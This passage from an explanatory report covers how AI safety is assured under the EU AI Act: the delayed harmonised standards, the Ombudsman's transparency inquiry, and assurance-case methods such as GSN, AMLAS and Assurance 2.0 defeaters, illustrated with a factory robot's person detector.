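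A wrong classification also does not always cause a dangerous failure. The robot photographs the same pedestrian many times, so it may miss her in one image and still stop in time. Mistaking a forklift for a pallet does no harm if the robot stops for both. But a model that misses a person in an unusual jacket will probably miss her in the next image too, so engineers cannot simply multiply the error rates of successive images. They can add a conventional sensor to help meet the target, which applies to the whole safety function rather than to the model alone.

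The error rates date from 2022, and better models narrow the gap but help less with the other problems. For instance, a better model may cope with a cyclist its developers never considered, but the manufacturer still has to give an assessor reason to believe that it will.

### Attempts to repair the standards

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have tried to extend functional safety to AI. In 2022, Adler and Klaes thought the draft of their technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 was heading towards a rule-based approach with new tables. The final report, published in January 2024, sorts AI technology into three classes by how well engineers can apply functional safety to it. Class I technology can meet the existing standards. For Class II, the existing standards do not suffice, but engineers can identify other methods that give the system the necessary properties. For Class III, no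 such methods are known. The report also distinguishes between uses, because a model that makes safety decisions needs stricter treatment than one that a safe design keeps out of those decisions.

This classification is more cautious than a simple table because it allows the conclusion that nobody yet knows how to make a certain technology safe enough. It still requires an argument. Whether a pedestrian detector belongs in Class II or Class III depends on whether its manufacturer can name methods that work, and someone has to judge whether they do. A technical report also contains no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot claim to comply with it.

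Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, should change that. A technical specification may contain requirements, and the committee has planned separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, still listed the series as under development in July 2026.

AI already has many standards. According to the same data sheet, the international AI committee had published 44 documents by July 2026 and was working on 48 more. The published documents include a series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, which could help the robot's manufacturer choose tests. Many of the others deal with terminology, data quality or management. Some industries have standards, such as UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800, that instead call for an assurance case.

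### The Commission's request and the missed deadlines

International standards have no special status under the AI Act unless Europe adopts them and the Commission lists them. The Act relies on its own programme of harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. The Commission formally asked them for standards in May 2023, a year before the Act became law.

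The Commission's request covered ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. It set a deadline of 30 April 2025. In *EU Standardization Supporting the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), Skadden expected a delay until the end of 2025 because the subjects were complex and the standards bodies had limited resources. A newsletter by Adam Leon Smith gives August 2025 as the scheduled date and reports that CEN and CENELEC then postponed adoption until 2026.

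Problems with the draft standards caused part of the delay. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered. The European Commission later described the results in a letter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Also in 2025, the Commission replaced its request for the standards with a new one based on the final text of the Act.

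Adopting an existing international standard would have been quicker, and the obvious candidate for quality management was ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. The Commission examined it and rejected it for this purpose because its overall objective and its meaning of "risk" differ from the Act's. The Act is about risks to the people a system affects, while a company's management system may also deal with risks to the company. The British standards body, BSI, gives more practical reasons in its *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026). It found nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 on reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities and notified bodies, both of which Article 17 of the Act requires. A company may also choose which of the standard's controls to apply, whereas Article 17 is compulsory.

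In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took what they called an exceptional and temporary measure to speed up the work. A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which national members and other interested parties comment on the draft, and then a formal vote. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee may now skip the vote if the enquiry has a positive outcome, and deal with the comments in the next version of the standard. A standard could therefore be published with a real flaw that a trade union or consumer group had already pointed out. The Commission's own review before listing offers some protection against this.

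By February 2026, the Commission was "concerned by the delay" and had urged the two organisations to act. It was considering guidance for providers but had no plans at that stage to write common specifications, which the Act allows as a substitute for standards. It would reconsider that decision if the finished standards proved inadequate.

### What the first listed standard covers

The first standard to emerge was EN 18286:2026, on quality management. Its public enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286*. It then went to a formal vote, which CEN's *EN 18286* (2026) says closed on 11 June. The Commission later listed it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date it became applicable.

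Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that a provider that follows EN 18286 now has a presumption of conformity with Article 17. This is useful because Article 17 requires written procedures for many things, and a company can now learn from one document what authorities will expect. The standard does little to settle whether a particular system is good enough, although CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), states that it "changes everything". Under a quality management system, the robot's manufacturer must have a procedure for testing its pedestrian detector, keep the records and correct faults. It could do all this conscientiously and still sell a detector that misses too many people, because the standard is about the company and applies in the same way to every sector.

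EN 18286 also does not let the maker of a face recognition system avoid a notified body. Avoiding one depends on standards for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which concern the system itself, and the Commission has not listed any such standards.

EN 18286 makes the gap in point 7 of Annex IV matter in practice. A provider that follows the standard has applied a harmonised standard, and could claim that it therefore need not describe how it made its system accurate. But Article 17 still requires the provider to state how it will comply with any requirement that harmonised standards do not cover. At present they cover none of the requirements for the system itself, so a provider that follows EN 18286 properly will soon have to explain how it will meet them.

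### The standards still in preparation

Portail Qualité lists the main drafts as of July 2026, but other records show a later or more exact stage for some of them. CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) gives the dates for the logging draft, CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) gives the dates for the cybersecurity draft, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the dates of the German enquiry on risk management.

| Draft | Subject | Status |
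|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft of May 2026; German enquiry closed on 11 November 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Submitted to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Under development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Under development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision | Under development in July 2026 |
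| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Submitted to enquiry on 7 May 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Under development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Under development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | Under development in July 2026 |

The cybersecurity draft reached its enquiry more than eight months later than CEN had scheduled, and the logging draft more than fifteen months later. The committee has also reorganised the series while writing it. The May draft on risk management refers to a single document on logging, transparency and human oversight, but by July that document had been replaced by three. A provider preparing from the drafts would have to keep checking that the documents it referred to still existed.

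Accuracy and robustness matter most for the factory robot, and the Commission asked for standards on both. Portail Qualité's selection contains no general European draft on either, only the one on computer vision. That draft is relevant to the robot, which recognises people with cameras, but it would be no use for software that ranks job applicants by their CVs, although the international committee is preparing evaluation methods for language processing.

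The standards could still arrive before the law applies. EN 18286 took almost nine months from the end of its enquiry to its listing. If the risk management standard took as long from the end of the German enquiry, the Commission would list it in August 2027, four months before providers of recruitment or credit scoring software have to comply. Skipping the formal vote might save some time, but the standard could take longer because risk management is more contentious than quality management and the Commission may send the standard back. Even on this schedule, a company would have to design its risk management from a draft, because it could hardly do the work in four months.

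### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Harmonised standards have legal effect, but private organisations write them. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the clients of any consultants among them, and the committee's minutes and working documents.

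The European Commission replied that it did not hold the experts' affiliations and did not directly receive the agendas and minutes. Under the code of conduct for all technical work in CEN and CENELEC, participants who use information from outside the official minutes may not reveal who else took part, or who they work for, without consent. The Commission disputed that industry dominates. In a questionnaire the committee circulated in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of JTC 21. These figures do not show who drafts the text or who can afford to attend every meeting. The Commission also considered it reasonable for industry to have a central role, since companies have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards.

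In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public has an overriding interest in access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission applies this ruling only to standards it has listed, not to drafts or minutes. But in April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission that the court had left open whether the public might have a similar interest in the documents behind a standard. Her letter, published with the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), asked for a meeting about what the Commission could do to make the standards bodies more open.

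The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that she was satisfied that the Commission keeps the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of a standard before approving it. But she encouraged the Commission to use its available means to get those bodies to work more transparently, and made a series of suggestions, which she cannot compel the Commission to follow.

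If a standard recommends a measure without explaining why it suffices, an assessor would naturally look for the reasons in the committee's papers, but these are secret. When a manufacturer builds a product that the committee did not have in mind, neither the manufacturer nor the assessor can easily find out whether those reasons still apply.

### Whether a general standard can set thresholds

Adler and Klaes could fairly write in 2022 that no harmonised standard suited learned safety functions. That has changed for parts of the AI Act, because a standard now covers quality management and drafts would cover logging, data, bias and most of the other subjects in the Commission's request. It is less certain that any of them will settle how much risk is acceptable in a particular use.

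prEN 18228, on risk management, is the draft that comes closest to this question. It defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and it covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety. A provider would have to identify hazards, estimate the risks, reduce them in a set order of preference and test the result. It would also have to decide beforehand, under a policy set by its management, which remaining risks it will accept. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires the provider's criteria to be objective, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

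The Commission might object that prEN 18228 lets providers set their own acceptable level of risk. Under the checklist it uses to review standards, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and should contain tests that anyone can repeat and verify objectively. Two providers could follow prEN 18228 with equal care and settle on very different error rates for the same kind of robot. There is a precedent, however, in ISO 14971, on risk management for medical devices, which also leaves the acceptable level of risk to the manufacturer. The Commission has listed its European version. But a notified body examines the more dangerous medical devices, which is not the case for most high-risk AI. The maker of recruitment software, for example, would choose its own criteria and then assess itself against them.

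The committee has a good reason to avoid figures. Whether a miss rate is acceptable depends on the severity of the possible harm, the machine's speed, the number of people nearby and the other safeguards, which the committee cannot know when writing a standard for every sector. A detector that misses one person in a thousand might be acceptable on a light cart that moves at walking pace and stops on contact, but not on a loaded forklift.

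IEC 61508 does set numerical targets for many industries at once, by grading the risk first and giving more dangerous functions stricter figures. An AI standard could use the same method for physical injuries, but it would have to apply the figures to learned software, and IEC 61508 avoids setting such figures for software. Discrimination is harder to grade. There is no agreed scale for comparing a wrongly rejected job application with a wrongly refused loan, and often nobody can even count the errors. A person can check a pedestrian detector's output by looking at the image, but a company that rejects an applicant never learns how well she would have done the job.

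Thresholds are more realistic in standards for a single use. A committee for driverless vehicles in closed factory halls could agree on typical speeds, weights and numbers of pedestrians, and derive a maximum miss rate from them. Many of the several hundred harmonised standards for machinery are this narrow, and industry took decades to write them. For AI, the committee would also need experience with products that are only now reaching the market, and it would have to revise the figures as the models improved.

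The horizontal drafts, which apply across all sectors, could still make such figures easier to defend. If prEN 18281 gives providers a common method for measuring the accuracy of computer vision, an assessor can compare one detector with another and ask why the weaker one should be good enough. Under the current draft of prEN 18228, the robot's manufacturer would have to use its own risk analysis to answer that question and to explain why it chose a limit of, say, one missed person in 100,000 rather than one in 10,000.

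## How an assurance case is built

A manufacturer that sets its own limits must justify them in a form that an assessor can check, such as an assurance case as defined in ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026. An assurance case must be auditable, so an outsider should be able to trace any claim to the test report or analysis that supports it.

### Claims, reasoning steps and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the robot stops before it reaches a person". The top-level claim depends on who writes the assurance case. Adler and Klaes explain that a supplier makes claims about the properties of its component, and a manufacturer claims that the whole system is acceptably safe for its intended use. The factory that runs the system claims that it is acceptably safe as the factory actually uses it.

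A reasoning step connects a claim to the sub-claims it follows from. In an example from KAN's article, a product can be safe only if its electrical hazard is under control, which requires an undamaged power cable, which in turn requires adequate insulation. Whoever builds the case keeps breaking claims down until a sub-claim can be supported directly by evidence, such as a test report, a measurement, a calculation or an expert's review.

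Context specifies what a claim is about, such as the version of the robot and the type of hall. An assumption is something the argument relies on without proving it, such as a dry floor. If the floor is wet, the argument no longer supports the claim about braking, even if the robot and the document are unchanged.

Many reasoning steps in real assurance cases are weaker than they look. Suppose a manufacturer argues that its robot is safe because the company has dealt with the risks of crushing, electric shock and fire. The conclusion follows only if the robot poses no other hazards. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) recommends adding this condition to the case as a "side claim", which needs its own evidence, such as a hazard analysis. The side claim makes the step deductive, meaning that the main claim must be true if all the claims supporting it are true. It also gives an assessor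 who disagrees a specific statement to challenge.

### Origins and notations

Bloomfield and Rushby date the "structured safety case" to the 1970s, when authors first had to explain how a system's design and tests combined to make it safe. The practice spread after the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha exploded and burned on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended in 1990 that the operator of every offshore installation submit a safety case to the regulator, and British regulations made this compulsory in 1992. Operators, who had previously mainly followed detailed rules, now had to explain why their own installation was safe.

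Early safety cases were long texts. According to *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (Wei, Kelly and colleagues, 2019), engineers often wrote them ambiguously, cross-references interrupted the argument, and readers could interpret it differently. In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of York developed the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to show such arguments as diagrams. Claims are "goals" in rectangles, reasoning steps are "strategies" in parallelograms, and references to evidence are "solutions" in circles. Other shapes hold context, assumptions and justifications, and a small diamond marks a goal that has no support yet. The current version of the standard, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), added ways to show challenges to an argument and extended the notation for splitting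 a case into modules. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) is a simpler notation with the three elements in its name.

The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), maintained by an industry consortium called the Object Management Group (OMG), is meant for software tools. It defines which elements a case may contain and how they may connect, so that one company's tool can read a case from another's. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026) lists version 2.3, from October 2023, as the formal version and version 2.4, from September 2026, as a beta. Wei and colleagues, who helped create both GSN and SACM, recommend SACM partly because a piece of evidence in the diagram can link to the file itself. A tool can then warn the author when someone replaces a test report. It can also check that the boxes connect properly, but an engineer still has to judge whether the insulation is adequate.

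### A case for an infrared worker detector

Adler and Klaes sketch a component that reports whether a worker is in a certain area, using an infrared camera. They do not list the evidence, so the details below are illustrative. Suppose the camera hangs above an area that a mobile robot crosses, and the supplier's top-level claim is: "Whenever a worker is in the marked area, the component reports this to the robot within 0.2 seconds." If the software is a trained model, the supplier would have to replace "whenever" with a maximum failure probability. The supplier divides the claim into four sub-claims:

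| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The camera can see the whole area | Engineers moved a heat source across the floor and checked that it always appeared in the image | Nobody stacks goods in front of the camera |
| A worker looks warmer than the background | Infrared images of people in several types of work clothing, at 5 to 28 °C | Clothing does not hide body heat, and the hall stays within this temperature range |
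| The software recognises the worker in the image | Tests on recordings of people standing, crouching and lying down, none of which the developers used for training | The camera delivers a current, undistorted image |
| The report reaches the robot within 0.2 seconds | Timing measurements on a busy network | The factory's network is no busier than in the test |

The reasoning step is that if all four sub-claims are true, the component will report the worker in time. This step needs a side claim that the component cannot miss a worker in any other way. Evidence for the side claim could be a fault tree, which engineers draw by starting from a missed worker and working back through every cause they can find.

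The supplier cannot make the assumption about clothing true by choosing better parts, as it can with the assumption about the camera image. The outer surface of a thick insulated jacket stays close to air temperature, so the camera may pick up little of the person except the face. The supplier also does not know what workers will wear in future customers' factories. It therefore has to turn the assumption into a limit on use, and its instructions would allow the detector only where people wear types of clothing the supplier has tested.

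The robot's manufacturer must then pass the limit on to its customers or exclude cold stores from the robot's intended use. In the factory, the supplier's assumption becomes the claim that everyone who enters the area wears permitted clothing, and somebody has to support it. The evidence might be a written rule and a check at the door. The factory also has to consider visitors, because a driver who walks in from the loading bay in a ski jacket would make the claim false.

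A rule about clothing is a weak form of protection, and ISO 12100 requires technical protection before warnings to users. The manufacturer should therefore first consider a second sensor that does not depend on body heat, such as a laser scanner. The clothing would then matter less, but the manufacturer would have to add a claim to the argument that the two sensors do not miss people for the same reason. Misplaced goods, for instance, might block both.

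Under a checklist standard, the supplier could have produced almost the same documents, and an auditor would have ticked off the fault tree, the test report and the timing measurements. Nobody would have had to write down why these documents show that the detector is safe, so the checklist could have been complete even if the supplier had tested only people in shirts. In the assurance case, the tests appear directly below a claim about workers in general, so an auditor can see that testing only people in shirts does not support the claim, although the auditor still has to think of workers in jackets.

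Adler and Klaes suggest keeping the standards and using the documents those standards require as evidence in the case. They admit that a checklist takes less reasoning and can be faster and cheaper. A checklist is probably the better choice for a light barrier, which engineers have understood for decades.

### Modular cases

If the detector's supplier buys its camera from another company, the supplier cannot prove that the image is always current, but the camera's maker may be able to. In a modular assurance case, each company writes the argument for its own component and states the component's guarantees and demands. A guarantee is a property that the component will have, and a demand is an assumption that another component has to fulfil. The detector's supplier demands a warning if the image freezes, and the camera's maker guarantees one. Whoever assembles the system checks that every demand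 has a matching guarantee.

The camera's warning has to meet the detector's requirement exactly. If the detector needs the warning within 0.2 seconds and the camera gives it only after 0.5, a robot moving at 2 metres per second could travel another 0.6 metres towards a worker in the extra 0.3 seconds. The claim that relied on the warning then has no support, and neither does any claim above it, including the claim that the robot is acceptably safe. The manufacturer can buy a faster camera, add its own check for frozen images or slow the robot down. Otherwise, it has to withdraw the claim or restrict the robot's use so that the claim no longer depends on the warning.

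Companies could do part of this checking with software. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021) proposes a "Digital Dependability Identity" (DDI), a machine-readable assurance case that accompanies a component throughout its life. It links the argument to the models behind it, such as the hazard analysis, the system's architecture and the fault trees. *DEIS* (2021) describes how a supplier would convert its case into SACM and send it to the manufacturer, whose tools would help add it to the case for the whole system. If the supplier later changed its component, the tools could show which of the manufacturer's claims the change affected.

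Some machines are first connected in the field, after their makers have finished their assurance cases. For these, Schneider and colleagues present the Conditional Safety Certificate, a simpler, early form of the DDI. Their example is a hay baler that can steer and accelerate the tractor pulling it. The products on the market at the time worked only in fixed pairs that the two makers had analysed together, because nobody could analyse every possible combination. With the new certificates, the baler's maker would define several levels of guarantee, each with a logical condition except the default. When the farmer connected the machines, they would evaluate these conditions. At the highest level, the baler may use all its automatic functions. At the middle level, it may use them only in certain places, such as fields far from houses. The default level permits only very limited operation, for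 example without automatic steering.

A robot could treat an unmatched assumption in the same way:

*full speed is permitted if* (the image is current) AND (the hall is between 5 and 28 °C) AND (the clothing rule is in force)

If any condition is false, the robot would slow to a speed at which it is safe without the detector. The robot can check the first two conditions itself with suitable sensors. It has to rely on someone in the factory for the third, and that person may confirm the rule once and never enforce it.

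Schneider and colleagues warn that a combination of safe components is not automatically safe, so their certificates can also require checks on the whole combination. To protect trade secrets, a supplier could publish its guarantees and demands but keep the argument behind them secret. But Adler and Klaes point out that organisations know different things and can therefore find different counter-arguments. For example, the supplier understands infrared cameras and the factory knows its workers' jackets, so if neither can read the other's argument, both may overlook the problem.

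### AMLAS, a pattern for machine learning

If the detector's software is a trained model, the hardest sub-claim to support is that it recognises the worker. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a method from York for supporting such claims. Each of its six stages has a GSN pattern, a diagram with blanks for the developer to fill in.

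| Stage | Input | Output | What the developer argues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets these requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements; system and environment descriptions | Measurable requirements for the model, with a check of their validity | The measurable requirements express what the component's safety requirements intend |
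| 3. Data | Requirements for the model | Data requirements; separate data for development, internal testing and verification | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough |
| 4. Learning | Requirements for the model; development and internal test data | Trained model, log of design decisions, internal test results | The development approach was suitable and the model passes the internal tests |
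| 5. Verification | Model, its requirements and the verification data | Results of tests and, where possible, mathematical proofs | The model meets its requirements on data that its developers did not use |
| 6. Deployment | Model; system and environment descriptions; specification of the hardware and software it will run on | List of assumptions, results of tests in the complete system | The component still meets its safety requirements in the real system, and someone will deal with broken assumptions |

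Paterson and colleagues work through the stages for software that finds stop signs in a self-driving car's camera images. In the first stage, safety engineers consider how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, for instance by comparing the software with a careful human driver. The camera takes many images of each sign as the car approaches, so the software is allowed to miss the sign in some of them. The engineers require the software to detect a sign in 95% of images within 80 metres. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of images, since needless braking can cause a rear-end collision. The software must also place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

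In the second stage, the developers turn this into a score they can calculate, a "mean average precision" of at least 0.90. The model must also reach that score in rain, fog, glare and poor light, and when a sign is damaged or partly hidden. Because the score combines missed signs, false detections and errors of position, a model could do well on position and still miss too many signs. That makes the score a doubtful substitute for three separate requirements, so Paterson and colleagues require evidence that a model with this score meets all three. They also acknowledge that a single figure is rarely enough to define safe performance.

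The third stage produces the data. The example's images come from Germany, so the developers must remove signs that British roads do not have. They also need images of every feasible combination of the listed conditions. With four levels each for rain, fog and glare, and three each for light, obstruction and damage, there are up to 1,728 combinations. The developers find too few images with heavy rain and add artificial ones, so they must also show that the artificial rain is realistic enough.

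In the fourth stage, the developers start from a model that an autonomous truck has used, train many candidates and choose among those that meet the requirements. They log why they chose a particular balance between missed signs and false detections. Independent testers must carry out the fifth stage, because the developers might fit the model to the test. The testers look for difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. They may also be able to prove mathematically that small changes to an image will not change the result, but such proofs are not yet practical for many of the large networks that industry uses.

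In the sixth stage, engineers repeat the tests on the car's computer, because it needs a compressed version of the model, which may be less accurate. They also plan how to monitor the model in use. This monitoring can reveal errors made in the first stage. When developers applied AMLAS to software that supports the diagnosis of prostate cancer, they discovered a new hazard only during deployment. The software could correctly detect a cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the developers had to revise their hazard analysis.

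Under AMLAS, the infrared detector's supplier would have to treat clothing as a condition in the second stage and collect images of different jackets in the third. AMLAS would not specify how many jackets to test or how many missed workers to allow. KAN notes in its article that AMLAS does not define "sufficiently safe", and the word "sufficient" appears in the patterns for most stages. Paterson and colleagues list how to choose precise metrics and justify data requirements among their open questions. As with the draft standard on risk management, the criterion for acceptable risk has to come from elsewhere.

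AMLAS also covers only part of machine learning, as it was designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before they go into use. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method to software that learns by trial and error. The original does not cover large language models, so the maker of a recruitment tool based on one would have to change its patterns considerably.

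### Recording doubts

A developer who fills in a pattern wants to reach the top-level claim, and may notice supporting evidence more readily than problems. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, tries to counter this bias by making developers search for objections as part of the work. It calls an objection to any part of the argument a "defeater". An undercutting defeater is a reason the evidence does not justify the claim, for example that the supplier tested the previous version of the detector. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a recording in which the detector missed someone.

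Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, explain how to record one. Suppose an engineer suspects that workers who have just left a cold store are hard to see, even in permitted jackets, because the fabric is still cold. She attaches this doubt to the sub-claim that a worker looks warmer than the background. Somebody then has to investigate it and record the investigation as a small argument of its own, with claims and evidence. Meanwhile, the doubt already affects the rest of the case:

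| State of the defeater | Effect on the claim it challenges |
|---|---|
| Nobody has finished investigating it | The claim is unsupported |
| The investigation confirms it ("sustained") | The claim is unsupported until the developers change the argument or the product |
| The investigation disproves it ("refuted") | The claim stands, and the defeater stays in the file as a comment |
| The developers accept it as a "residual risk" | The claim stands, provided they have justified why the risk is negligible |

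If a claim is unsupported, so is every claim that depends on it, including the top-level claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same rule to cases for the most advanced AI models. In the example, the supplier might film workers for ten minutes after they leave the cold store. If they are clearly visible on camera from the start, the doubt is refuted, and the next engineer who has the same doubt can read why. If they are not, the supplier could add a waiting time to the conditions of use or fit a second sensor. It could hardly accept the risk as negligible, because the robot might hit someone.

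Bloomfield and colleagues classify a claim as true, false or unsupported. An unsupported claim has not been shown to be true, but it may be. For example, if the camera cannot see one corner of the area, the supplier has failed to show that the area is safe. The robot may still never hit a worker there, because it may never enter that corner. A false sub-claim therefore normally makes the claim above it unsupported rather than false.

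Assurance 2.0 also has a test for weak evidence. The assessor asks how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure, which the codebreaker and statistician I. J. Good developed, is

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

where P(E | C) is the probability of seeing evidence E if claim C is true. Let C be the claim that the detector can see people in insulated jackets, and E a perfect result in a test with people in shirts. The test would go equally well whether or not the detector can cope with jackets. If both probabilities are 0.9, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the evidence is worthless for this claim, however many people took part. A perfect result with people in jackets might have a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.01 if it is false. The ratio is then 90, and the base-10 logarithm is almost 2. Bloomfield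 and Rushby do not usually recommend calculating such figures, since engineers would have to guess the probabilities. They consider it enough to ask the two questions and answer "low", "medium" or "high".

GSN has been able to show challenges since version 3, but it leaves more to the author. Bloomfield and colleagues note that it has no separate value for "unsupported", and that practitioners decide for themselves how far a successful challenge spreads and whether to keep old challenges in the finished diagram. They prefer their own stricter rules, but under those rules a single vague doubt leaves the whole case open until someone has dealt with it.

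Large cases can attract many doubts. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) examines 171 defeaters that an AI system generated for two industrial cases, one with 317 elements for a car's adaptive cruise control and one with 506 for the machine protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The study breaks each defeater down into what is wrong, where in the argument the flaw lies and why it matters. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a form with further fields for how serious the doubt is and which assumptions the engineers made when they judged it. The engineers are expected to give reasons even when they dismiss a doubt. If the supplier had dismissed the worry about cold jackets because the factory's jackets were thin, the factory could see from the card that it should reconsider the worry before buying thicker ones.

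## Turning the Act's requirements into claims that can be checked

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which no test can show directly. The provider has to replace "appropriate" with two claims. The first states a limit and the conditions in which it applies, for instance that a factory robot's detector misses at most one person in 100,000 in halls lit to at least 200 lux. Test results can support or refute this claim. The second claim is that the limit is strict enough for the robot's intended use. The provider has to argue for this claim too because it chose the limit itself, and the evidence has to come from sources other than these tests, such as the risk analysis or a comparison with human forklift drivers.

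Article 10 requires data that are "sufficiently representative", Article 13 requires operation that is "sufficiently transparent", and Article 14 requires effective human oversight. The provider has to work out what each of these means for its own system.

### The Fraunhofer IKS method

Heidemann, Herd and colleagues (2024), in *The European Artificial Intelligence Act*, a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, derive such claims from a "product quality model". This is a structured list of properties that engineers use to specify and measure the quality of software. The standard ISO/IEC 25059 contains one for AI systems, which the institute's researchers had extended in *Navigating the EU AI Act* (2024) with properties such as transparency and human oversight. The white paper assigns several properties to each of Articles 9 to 15. The table shows a selection, with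 illustrative claims for the robot's detector:

| Article | Some of the assigned properties | Possible claim |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Risk identification, testability | The hazard analysis covers every way in which a detection error could injure someone |
| 10, data | Representativeness, completeness, data fairness | The test images cover the clothing, postures and skin tones of the people in the permitted halls |
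| 11, technical documentation | Documentability, traceability | An assessor can trace each test result to the version of the model that produced it |
| 12, record-keeping | Traceability, monitorability | The log shows what the detector reported in the ten seconds before any collision |
| 13, transparency | Interpretability, user transparency | Supervisors who have read the instructions can name the conditions in which the detector is unreliable |
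| 14, human oversight | Explainability, intervenability | A worker anywhere in the area can stop the robot within two seconds |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Functional correctness, robustness, resistance | The detector stays within its permitted miss rate when the lens is dusty |

"Robustness" is as vague as "appropriate robustness" and can't be tested as it stands, so Heidemann and colleagues turn each property into a "design contract" between companies in the supply chain. The contracts consist of guarantees and assumptions, as in a modular assurance case, but they also cover properties other than safety and include companies that only supply data. Each company then draws an argument tree in Goal Structuring Notation. The top claim is that the company's part has the property, the sub-claims are its guarantees, and the evidence is whatever the company must produce.

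The white paper sketches three such trees:

- In an automated parking system, the company that installs the traffic sign recogniser guarantees traceability. It has to show that the parking system includes the recogniser's logging functions and that documents explain how the parts interact.
- In a robot that inspects components beside human workers, the developer of the person detector guarantees fairness. The detector's output must not be biased for or against any protected group, assuming that the training data represent the people on site in every lighting condition.
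- In a brain-computer interface, which lets people control devices through their brain activity, the developer of an image classifier guarantees explainability.

The brain-computer interface example has the most detailed evidence. Its argument starts from Article 14, on human oversight, because the white paper assigns explainability to that article. Doctors usually rely on the classifier and review its results only afterwards, so they need to know what each result depended on. The developer adds a module that produces saliency maps, heat maps of the pixels that most influenced a result.

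In the contract, the developer guarantees that the maps are of high quality and correctly identify the important regions, with the share of pixels covered falling within an accepted range. The contract assumes that the training data represent the images the classifier will process in use, and that the classifier is accurate and robust enough "on training data". The tree divides the top claim into sub-claims that the module meets a minimum standard of implementation, suits its intended use and is technically effective. The evidence is the module's documentation, an analysis of what users want to do with it, and a justification of the chosen method.

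An assessor can follow this argument from the article to a specific document, but it has gaps. A classifier may do well on its training data and fail on new images, so the assumption about accuracy should cover images it has not seen. The "accepted range" has no figure. More seriously, Article 14 is about what the doctor can do, and a map may show the right pixels without helping a doctor notice a wrong result. To show that the maps help, the provider would have to give doctors results with known errors, some with maps and some without, and compare how many errors they catch. The white paper only demonstrates a method, so the missing figures are understandable, but a provider that copied the tree would leave out the claim that matters most for oversight, which is that the maps help doctors notice errors.

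### Lists of checks

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) links the law to verification activities without building an argument. It sorts the Act's obligations into 11 requirements. Seven follow the ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019, and the other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. The paper divides the requirements into 48 sub-requirements and attaches 66 activities drawn from standards, data protection law, an auditors' manual and scientific papers. Each activity is either a "control", which examines procedures and safeguards, or a "test", which measures how the system behaves. The paper also records whether each activity concerns the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product.

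Of the 66 activities, 53 are controls and 13 are tests. All seven activities for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over at any time. An assessor could complete all seven without measuring how often operators notice that they should take over.

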